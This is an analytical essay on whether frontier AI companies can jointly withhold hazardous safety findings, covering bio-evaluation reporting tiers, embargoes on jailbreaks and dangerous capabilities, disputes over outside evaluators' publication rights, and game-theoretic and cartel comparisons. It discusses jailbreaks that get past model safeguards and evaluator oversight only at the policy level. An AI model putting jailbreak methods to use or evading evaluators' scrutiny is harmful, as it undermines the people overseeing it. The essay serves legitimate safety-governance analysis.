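The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers. The brief came out on 18 March, ten days before the Forum announced its information-sharing agreement, and presents member firms' preliminary thinking after discussions with experts. Under its cautious default, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information or attention hazard.

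| Audience | What it should receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question and general field; the type of test; participants' expertise; the models tested; sample tasks; how the testers analysed the results; headline findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks, including government agencies, chosen researchers and other AI developers | Fully specified threat models; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results; techniques for getting more capability out of a model |
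| Only those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities; details of training data; private datasets |

A *threat model* here is an account of how someone could use the AI model to cause harm. Suppose a developer runs a trial to see whether its model helps beginners fix mistakes in a virology procedure. The public would learn what kind of trial it was, how much training the participants had, how well they did, and the overall level of risk before and after the developer added safeguards. It would also see a sample question, perhaps with the name of the virus removed. Other developers could receive the detailed design and the threat model behind it, though the brief would keep threat models for the most severe harms mostly private. If a particular prompt got past the model's safeguards, that prompt would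 go only to people who need it to make a decision.

Experts disagreed about whether developers should publish techniques for getting more capability out of a model. Many were in favor, because other researchers can't interpret or repeat a test without knowing how hard the testers pushed the model. The Frontier Model Forum found too little consensus to recommend publication and placed the techniques in the middle tier. It suggested that developers could still publish a rough measure of effort, such as the hours testers spent. This seems a good compromise, since the hours give readers some idea of how thorough a test was but would hardly help an attacker.

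The brief's advice on specific vulnerabilities is harder to reconcile with the Forum's other work. It says firms should not share these even with trusted networks, and it counts other AI developers in those networks. Yet jailbreaks are the Forum's leading example of what members can exchange under the agreement. The two documents may be compatible, because a competitor whose model has the same flaw arguably needs to know about it. The brief also allows a firm to tell trusted networks that a model can be exploited, as long as it doesn't reveal which model or how. A competitor could do little with such a warning except test its own models more thoroughly.

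Many of the categories depend on the test results. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test exposed a flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. Another passage seems to allow naming a model that is already publicly available so that outside experts can help, and the brief doesn't fully reconcile the two. Some experts also wanted more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, and less when the model has crossed a threshold.

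That is sensible for each report taken alone, but readers can learn from what is missing, so a developer that wants to hide its worst results without signalling them has to hide some harmless ones too. Suppose that one test in ten has an alarming result, and that a developer omits the model's name every time this happens but in only 5% of other cases. A report without a name would then have about a 69% chance of containing an alarming result. If the developer also omitted the name from half of its harmless reports, that figure would fall to 18%, but the public would lose a lot of harmless information.

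The tiers are recommendations, and the brief contains no penalty for a firm that ignores them. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Frontier Model Forum publishes material on AI and biology only after domain experts have reviewed it carefully. A member can still publish its own report without any outside review.

### Why a capability may have no patch

Software security has an established routine for handling hazardous findings, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and they agree to delay publication (an embargo) while the maker writes a fix. Once the maker releases the fix, the researcher publishes the details and gets credit for the finding. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it passes even if the maker has done nothing, because a slow company could otherwise leave its customers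 exposed indefinitely. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator can tell all of them and set a single publication date.

This routine is easy to accept because the delay is short, the researcher loses nothing by waiting, and publication usually does more good than harm once users have installed the fix. It suits jailbreaks fairly well, since developers can usually block them quickly. The Forum's biology brief likewise lets firms share specific vulnerabilities more widely after the developer has patched them or after a preset period, for example 12 months.

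A dangerous capability is much harder to patch. If testers find that a model can guide a beginner through weapons work, its developer can add filters or train the model to refuse. But these measures protect only that model, and the method that revealed the capability may still work on every comparable model, including those whose developers add no filters.

Waiting can also make such a finding more dangerous. A method for extracting dangerous help from a closed model matters more as open-weight models catch up, whereas a software flaw matters less as users update. If open-weight models lag in biology by about the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for hacking, then by the end of a 12-month embargo, anyone could be able to download a model to use the method on.

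Developers could tie the end of an embargo to a condition rather than a date, such as suppliers of synthetic DNA agreeing to screen orders for the relevant sequences. Someone then has to judge whether the condition has been met, and a company that prefers secrecy can always say it hasn't. For capabilities, a date when the firms must reconsider the decision seems better than a date when the details automatically become public. The brief sets neither kind of date for the threat models and detailed methods in its middle tier.

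### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more demanding scheme, *coordinated pausing*, in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites it in a list of ways developers can collaborate. Felstead describes a pause as an agreement to stop development if a model breaches certain safety thresholds. The pause gives developers time to investigate and reduce the danger. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers notified of a dangerous capability at another firm also stop publishing related research.

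This goes further than a software embargo, which restrains only the people who know about the flaw, because firms that haven't made the discovery would also stop publishing. That directly addresses independent rediscovery, since a firm that doesn't understand the danger could otherwise publish the information an attacker still lacks, much as the Berkeley physicists nearly did with plutonium in 1940.

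The word "related" again raises the problem of how firms can agree to withhold a finding without revealing it. If the notice covers all of biology, it stops a great deal of harmless research and firms will soon resent it. If it covers only one step in assembling one family of viruses, the other five companies can infer almost exactly what the sixth has found. A list of topics that the firms wrote in advance would help, because the notice could then refer to an item on it.

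Pausing development costs a company far more than staying silent does. A firm that can trigger a pause could also use one to slow a competitor that is about to release a product, so every notice would attract suspicion. Developers could avoid both problems by adopting the restriction on publishing without the pause. This weaker version wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model, but it might keep instructions out of public view while specialists study the finding. (Whether competition law would allow either version is a separate question.)

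Developers could set up such a scheme directly with each other instead of through the Forum. Felstead argues that direct relationships could support binding commitments, and deeper technical exchange than an industry body supports. He wants the law to allow both arrangements.

### What company frameworks promise

A company's promise to warn its rivals would naturally go in its safety framework, which explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already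 does.

The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for coordination than the scores. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pauses in development. A promise to warn competitors would be nearly worthless to them if it were worded this way. A firm deciding whether to withhold a finding needs to know that its rivals *will* tell it about theirs, and how soon and in how much detail they will do so.

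Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors. The assessors worried that this practice could lower standards across the industry. It also complicates withholding, because a firm can't compare its risk with results that its rivals keep secret. But if rivals reveal that their models have the same dangerous ability, the firm may relax its own safeguards on the grounds that its model adds little to the danger.

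The assessors found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without clearly justifying the change. They noted that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes. The law may also encourage vague commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that wrote "we will notify every competitor within seven days" would take on a liability that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. Regulators could remove this incentive by requiring every company to give the same notice.

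### The case against secrecy among companies

All these schemes would leave the public knowing less than the companies do. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues against that in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Her subject is the risk that people lose control of AI systems, where she thinks the science is too immature for anyone to rely on a company's or an evaluator's summary.

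Cotra argues in part that publication helps the companies themselves. Researchers at AI developers read each other's papers and safety reports to learn how competitors train and monitor their models, because sharing such details privately is socially and legally hard. She acknowledges that a private programme could do this in theory, but says that people have tried it and found it very difficult. The Forum describes private sharing much more positively.

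Publication also lets scientists outside AI companies take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have much less to gain from rapid development, so Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Publication also lets readers judge the evaluators, since readers can't tell from a verdict alone whether an investigation was tough or friendly.

This is a strong objection to rivals sharing evidence about a company's training, monitoring or accidents only with each other. It is weaker against withholding a jailbreak or the answer key to a weapons test, because publishing those would help attackers much more than it would help scientists. Cotra herself accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, and notes that METR didn't publish its own prompts from the Hugging Face investigation.

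The usual reply is that companies can withhold a finding from the public and still share it with some outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Governments could play a similar role, and for weapons-related findings they often have expertise that evaluators lack. But an agency that learns of a flaw may prefer to exploit it, and citizens can't easily check what it does with the information.

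### The dispute over evaluators' reports

How well the reply works depends on what evaluators may publish, which became openly disputed in October 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators working on their premises could publish.

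Those people said the companies feared that evaluators would carry their trade secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can include what the company considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

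Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

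Anthropic's position had apparently shifted by 8 October, and a week later it announced terms that were considerably better for evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions.

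Those terms had their first serious test on 5 November, with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen the company's private evidence and was still able to disagree with it publicly on an important point, which is good evidence that the right to publish conclusions is real.

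METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment on the points where a second opinion would have been most useful.

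METR quoted the company as saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell whether the main motive was caution or commercial advantage, as is also true when companies withhold training insights. A second evaluator with access to the full report could at least check whether METR's conclusions followed from the hidden evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of them, Apollo Research, on the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can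 say so. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

How freely an evaluator writes depends only partly on its formal rights. After METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face breach, they stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But Reuters noted that they also admitted worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. A company that can choose its evaluators has some influence over their reports even if it never asks for a change.

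Money can have a similar effect. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic would pay it directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

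Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't easily determine who is right. Either way, researchers now have a reason to consult a lawyer before telling an evaluator about an alarming finding.

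Some protections that companies want would also make evaluators less useful as intermediaries between rivals. One measure under discussion in October would have prevented evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR's team because evaluators may also work for competitors, and the team is also kept separate from its METR colleagues. These are reasonable ways to protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who can't compare what she sees at two companies can't notice that both have made the same hazardous discovery, or warn one that the other is about to publish it.

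## Whether joint secrecy holds without enforcement

Joint secrecy can fail because a company misjudges the danger of a finding, or because it recognizes the danger and publishes anyway. No court or regulator has a known role in enforcing the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and evaluators who can't compare what they see at two companies can't enforce an agreement between them. Without outside enforcement, joint secrecy lasts only as long as each company prefers it to publishing.

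The simplest way to test whether joint secrecy holds without enforcement is to assume that companies care only about their own interests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this assumption about companies' investment in safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), as a kind of worst case. They didn't believe it, and pointed out that employees care about the effects of their work and that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. The assumption is useful for secrecy too, because an arrangement that works for selfish companies doesn't depend on who runs them.

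### What companies gain from publishing and from silence

Publishing brings a company prestige, which helps it recruit researchers, many of whom want the world to read their work. An impressive capability result also attracts customers and investors. Even an alarming result can help, because a company that reports its own model's dangers may look more responsible than one that reports nothing.

Silence keeps useful methods from competitors. It also lets a company avoid blame, since a flaw that becomes public can lead to lawsuits, bad headlines or, as Anthropic learned with Claude Fable 5, export controls. How these gains compare depends on the finding:

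| Finding | What usually pays | What safety usually requires | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training insight | Silence | Silence | Hardly anywhere |
| Answer key for a dangerous test | Silence, since models can learn published answers and spoil the test | Silence | Hardly anywhere |
| Flaw in the company's own safeguards | Telling nobody | Telling rivals whose models may share it | Telling rivals |
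| Flaw in a rival's safeguards | Publishing, which embarrasses the rival | Telling the rival first | Timing and audience |
| Striking capability result | Publishing enough detail to convince people | Publishing the outline only | Details |
| Dangerous scientific result | Publishing first | Waiting until defenders are ready | Timing |

Companies would keep training insights and answer keys secret without an agreement, so their silence about these is no evidence that an agreement works. The test is whether they withhold a finding that they could profitably publish and that would help attackers. Incentives also vary by company. A company that is behind might publish a training insight to attract researchers, and open-weight developers publish a lot that closed ones keep secret.

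### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose that two companies hold the same dangerous scientific result, and each decides whether to publish without knowing what the other will do. Their choice could have either of two structures, which differ in a single number:

| What happens | Company's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Company's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 3 | 3 |
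| It publishes and its rival stays silent | 5 | 2 |
| It stays silent and its rival publishes | 0 | 0 |
| Both publish | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by publishing whatever its rival does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival publishes. Both companies therefore publish and get 1, though each would get 3 if both stayed silent. Promises don't help, because each company would want its rival to believe its promise of silence and would then publish anyway.

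The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Here a company wants to stay silent if it expects its rival to, and would publish only for fear that the rival will. If the rival stays silent with probability p, silence is worth 3p on average and publishing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so silence is better if p is above 0.5. Assurance that the rival will stay silent is therefore enough, and it can be easy to give. A clear public policy or a conversation between two research directors might provide it.

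As the group grows, it gets harder for a company to be confident that all its rivals will stay silent. Suppose a company has five rivals that decide independently, and silence benefits it only if all five keep quiet. With the same payoffs, the company must think each rival is about 87% likely to stay silent for its own silence to be worthwhile.

Different findings probably create different games. A company that published working instructions for a weapon would attract so much blame that publishing alone might be worth less to it than joint secrecy, which would make the game a stag hunt. A spectacular capability result is more likely to create a prisoner's dilemma, because the first company to publish gets most of the attention. Askell and colleagues note that any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse is only sometimes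 true. An arrangement that relies only on assurance that rivals will stay silent is therefore least reliable for the findings that companies most want to publish.

### A new finding every period

Companies that expect to deal with each other again may stay silent even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies face a new finding each period, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and each stays silent as long as neither has published. Once either publishes, both publish every later finding and each gets a payoff of 1 per period.

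How much a company cares about later periods depends on its *discount factor*, δ, which is the value it puts on a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 today. A company that stays silent forever gets:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A company that publishes now gets 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

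Silence lasts if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore:

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

An outsider, such as an open-weight developer that never joined the agreement, could also end the arrangement by publishing so much that silence becomes pointless. If this has a 20% chance of happening each period and leaves each company with 1 per period from then on, the benefits of silence survive into the next period with probability 0.8. Replacing δ with 0.8δ in the condition gives 0.8δ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.625 instead of 0.5.

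Both conditions are easy to meet by ordinary business standards. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a company would stay silent as long as the outsider's chance of ending the arrangement was below about 44% a year. If that chance were above 50%, the company would not stay silent however patient it was.

The greater danger is a single finding that is unusually valuable to publish. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no outsider, a company would withhold such a finding unless publishing it was worth more than 21. With the 20% risk from an outsider, this limit falls to about 8, because the company has a much less valuable future to protect. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on price fixing, describes a similar model in which a boom in demand makes cheating more tempting. A company that is about to seek investment, or has just fallen behind,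 might be similarly tempted by a single result.

Fast technical progress could also make companies less patient. Askell and colleagues warned that if AI advances quickly enough, competition may resemble a game that companies play only once. A company that expects next year's models to settle who leads the industry has little reason to keep to an arrangement that would benefit it the year after.

### How secrets differ from prices

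Economists often use this reasoning to study price cartels, whose members agree to charge more than they would under competition. A member can cheat by secretly giving discounts. When the others' sales fall, they can't always tell whether someone cheated or customers bought less, so they may start a price war against an innocent member. By contrast, a company that publishes a hazardous finding under its own name reveals its breach at once.

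AI companies can't make a published finding secret again the way a cartel can raise its prices again after a price war. Punishing the publisher protects only later findings, so it may achieve little if the first breach reveals the most dangerous thing the companies will ever discover.

If a jailbreak that six companies have shared appears anonymously on an online forum, they may be unable to tell whether one of them leaked it or a stranger discovered it independently. Cartels face the same problem when demand falls, because members can't easily tell whether their sales dropped because of weak demand or a rival's secret price cuts. The companies would break up the arrangement needlessly if they treated every such appearance as a breach, but if they never did, leakers could claim that an outsider had found the jailbreak.

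Private misuse of shared information is even harder to see. Suppose that a company quietly uses a rival's elicitation method to improve its own product, and gets 5 each period until the others catch it and 1 per period afterwards. If they catch it with probability q in each period, honesty pays only if:

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

If the others always notice misuse immediately, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain secrecy is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.8 if they catch misuse one time in four, and to 0.91 if they catch it one time in ten. The company with a discount factor of 0.9, which was patient enough to resist publishing in the earlier examples, would cheat in the last case.

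The punishment in the repeated game is also unrealistic. Five careful companies would not start publishing weapons instructions because a sixth had done so. They could exclude the sixth from future sharing, but it would still benefit from their silence. If exclusion leaves it with a payoff of 2 per period instead of 1, the threshold in the version without an outsider rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67.

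Exclusion also hurts companies unequally. A company that is far ahead may learn little from its rivals' warnings, yet it is the most likely to find dangerous capabilities first. If it would still get 3 per period after exclusion, the threshold rises to 1, meaning it would have to value the future exactly as much as the present. Excluding the leader would also hurt the other companies, because they would stop hearing about its discoveries. They would therefore be tempted to let it back in, and if the leader expects this, the threat of exclusion won't deter it.

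### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. Their paper is about investment in responsible development rather than secrecy, but each factor corresponds to part of the prisoner's dilemma above:

| Factor | Change in the example | How it applies to withholding |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company thinks its rival more likely to stay silent | Companies can see each other's publications but not private misuse |
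| Shared upside | Joint silence is worth more than 3 | Companies gain time to fix flaws, but rarely see the attacks they prevented |
| Low exposure | A company that stays silent alone gets more than 0 | A silent company may lose credit for the discovery |
| Low advantage | Publishing alone is worth less than 5 | The advantage is small for answer keys and large for striking results |
| Shared downside | Publication by both is worth less than 1 | An attack could bring blame or regulation on every developer |

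The third and fourth factors look easiest to change. If companies agreed to credit whoever could prove the earliest date for a finding, they would lose less by waiting and gain less by rushing to publish. This would settle who gets scientific credit but would not satisfy investors, who may want to see results now.

A company that sees less reason for its rival to publish will trust that rival more, and so be more willing to stay silent itself. Askell and colleagues describe how this can become a virtuous cycle, or a vicious one if a company visibly loses trust in another. They suggest that some forgiveness can be valuable because it stops one mistake or misunderstanding from destroying cooperation. Forgiveness makes more sense for an accidental disclosure than for a repeated one.

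The paper also argues that cooperation is harder between close competitors, because each has more to gain by exploiting the other's restraint. This is discouraging for frontier developers, whose capabilities seem close. OpenAI, for example, matched Anthropic's hacking results on one simulated network within weeks.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company can defect without meaning to, and that it may be unclear whether an agreement has been broken. All of these problems affect agreements to withhold findings. A rule against publishing answer keys for dangerous biology tests would be easy to check, but companies would argue about whether anyone had broken a promise to publish "responsibly".

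### Evidence from price cartels

Price cartels provide the largest body of evidence on agreements that rivals usually cannot enforce in court. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average across a range of studies. That average is misleading because many collapsed in less than a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted for decades.

The assumed 20% chance per period of an outsider ending joint secrecy also implies that secrecy lasts five periods on average, or five years if each period is a year. But the two clusters in the cartel data suggest that the risk isn't constant and may be much lower for arrangements that survive their first months. The Forum's agreement passed its first anniversary in March 2026. That is mildly encouraging, although the Forum's members, unlike members of a price cartel, who give up immediate sales, have made no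 known promise to give up publishing anything.

Cheating ended some cartels, but entry by new competitors and bargaining problems, especially when conditions changed, were more common causes of collapse. The threat from entry grew over time, while bargaining problems sometimes eased as members gained experience. For secrecy, the equivalent of entry is an outside developer making the same finding and publishing it. Developers would bargain over which findings to withhold, how long to withhold them, and whether a company with an especially valuable result deserves an exception.

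An outsider could do more damage to joint secrecy than to a cartel. A cartel can often survive losing some customers to a new producer by accepting lower profits, but once a single outsider publishes a complete, usable finding, the others have nothing left to protect. However, silence about a dangerous finding gives outsiders less reason to enter the field than a cartel's high prices do, unless they notice the silence and guess what is being withheld.

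Successful cartels relied more on monitoring one another than on punishment. Members reported regularly to one another or to third parties, and some sold through a joint agency. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein, 2011) reported that international cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against apparent cheating were more likely to. This may be partly because cartels retaliate when they are already in trouble. Still, it is a reason to prefer an arrangement that rewards AI companies for waiting to publish, for instance by protecting their claim to a discovery, over one that relies on expelling offenders.

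The number of members may matter less for secrecy than for price fixing. In a simple cartel model that Levenstein and Suslow describe, n equal members divide a fixed monopoly profit, and a cheater briefly takes all of it. The cartel holds only if the members' discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.83 for six. Developers don't divide the benefits of secrecy this way, because protecting one from attackers doesn't reduce another's protection. But each additional member could also leak.

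Cartels nevertheless have a strong advantage over joint secrecy because their members see the extra profit in their accounts every year. A company that withholds a finding may never know whether doing so prevented an attack, so an executive looking for savings could easily conclude that the restraint achieves nothing.

Even the evidence on cartels is limited, because researchers know most about those that authorities caught or that operated legally, and these may differ from the ones nobody discovered. Levenstein and Suslow also describe cartels that existed on paper for years with little sustained effect on prices, so a cartel's survival doesn't show that it worked. An agreement between AI companies could similarly last for years without changing what any of them publishes.

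### The 2012 bird flu pause

Biologists have tried something closer to joint withholding. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. On 20 December 2011, the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish only the main conclusions of the two studies, without details that could let others repeat them, according to Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The researchers reluctantly agreed, provided that the government created a system to give the details to legitimate scientists who needed them, as Canadian Poultry's *Scientists Behind Lab Bred Bird Flu Suspend Research For 60 Days* reported.

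A month later, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the two journals, according to Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012). They agreed not to do research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or to experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to their letter, quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) called such suspensions almost unheard of and knew of only one other in American biomedical research, the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s.

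The researchers extended the pause well beyond 60 days so that authorities could review safety and security conditions. After almost eight months, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* argued that approved laboratories should resume work, because some countries had met the conditions and others were close. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues later declared the pause over on the same grounds in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*.

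The attempt to keep the details out of print was less successful. Journals had published both papers, which described how to make forms of the virus that spread between mammals, by the time *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) appeared on 26 June. The second paper, from Fouchier's team, reported that as few as five mutations enabled the virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Both papers came out about six months after the government's request, while the pause on experiments was still in force.

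This was an open change of decision rather than a secret breach, and publication may have helped other scientists prepare for a natural outbreak. But the case shows that stopping work together can be much easier than keeping finished work secret. If every laboratory pauses, none can use the time to overtake the others, so each needs only assurance that the rest will comply. The two teams with finished papers, however, had results to defend and stood to gain credit for them.

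AI companies want credit, as the flu researchers did, but the researchers had other reasons to cooperate. They belonged to a small field, needed specialised laboratories, and depended on governments and institutions for permission to continue. A private AI developer with its own computers depends less on others. The researchers also had a strong say in when the pause ended, and they ended it before every country had met the conditions. Companies that could decide for themselves when a secret was safe to publish would face similar pressure to decide early.

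### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments, using only information the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored each company independently. They agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

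The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The scores for sharing information varied greatly:

| Indicator | Share of companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 56% |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism that shares information on risks | 44% |
| Shares non-public information with government | 12.5% |

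All 16 companies met the first indicator because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Far fewer gave evidence that any useful information had reached anyone. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the government indicator, through agreements that let the institute test their models. Joining a forum requires little of a company, so membership is weak evidence of what it will do when sharing information or staying silent is against its interests.

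The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members may have joined because they already cared more about safety, or may simply have published more about what they do, so the gap doesn't establish that the Forum made them more reliable. Some of the other ten mostly don't develop models, so parts of the commitments were poorly suited to them. Most of the companies that met the third indicator did so by belonging to the Forum, but one indicator out of 30 can explain only about three percentage points of the gap.

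A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. It does not prove that a company broke its word. Apart from a commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and some may have kept security measures private for good reasons. The data end before the Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025, so the study can't show whether that agreement has improved matters.

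The White House commitments mostly required companies to take actions that leave evidence, such as documents about a testing programme. A promise to withhold findings leaves much less to check, so the study's most relevant result is about incentives. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not meet the separate indicator for reporting limitations. Companies apparently need little encouragement to publish what makes their products look good, including some results that a withholding agreement would have to cover.

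### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February, Anthropic removed that commitment in the third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), because it expected its competitors not to match it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cited an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

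Anthropic's pledge had an escape clause, though many people had understood it as unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had still been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself.

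Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the level of danger depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to an expectation that others would not cooperate, which is how cooperation fails in a stag hunt.

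Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, so tests of biological risk could not show whether the danger was low or high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers.

Ambiguous thresholds would also cause problems for joint secrecy. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Companies that had to withhold every finding they classified as hazardous would have a similar reason to classify a marketable result as harmless.

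Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a significant lead on a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

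Conditional promises of this kind are a sensible response to a stag hunt, and they may suit withholding better than they suit safety measures. A company can't easily verify how well a rival protects its models, but it can see whether the rival has published an answer key it had agreed to withhold. Six companies could each promise to keep such material private as long as the other five did. The promise would not usefully address private misuse, and a company that used one rival's lapse as an excuse to publish everything would do more damage than the lapse did.

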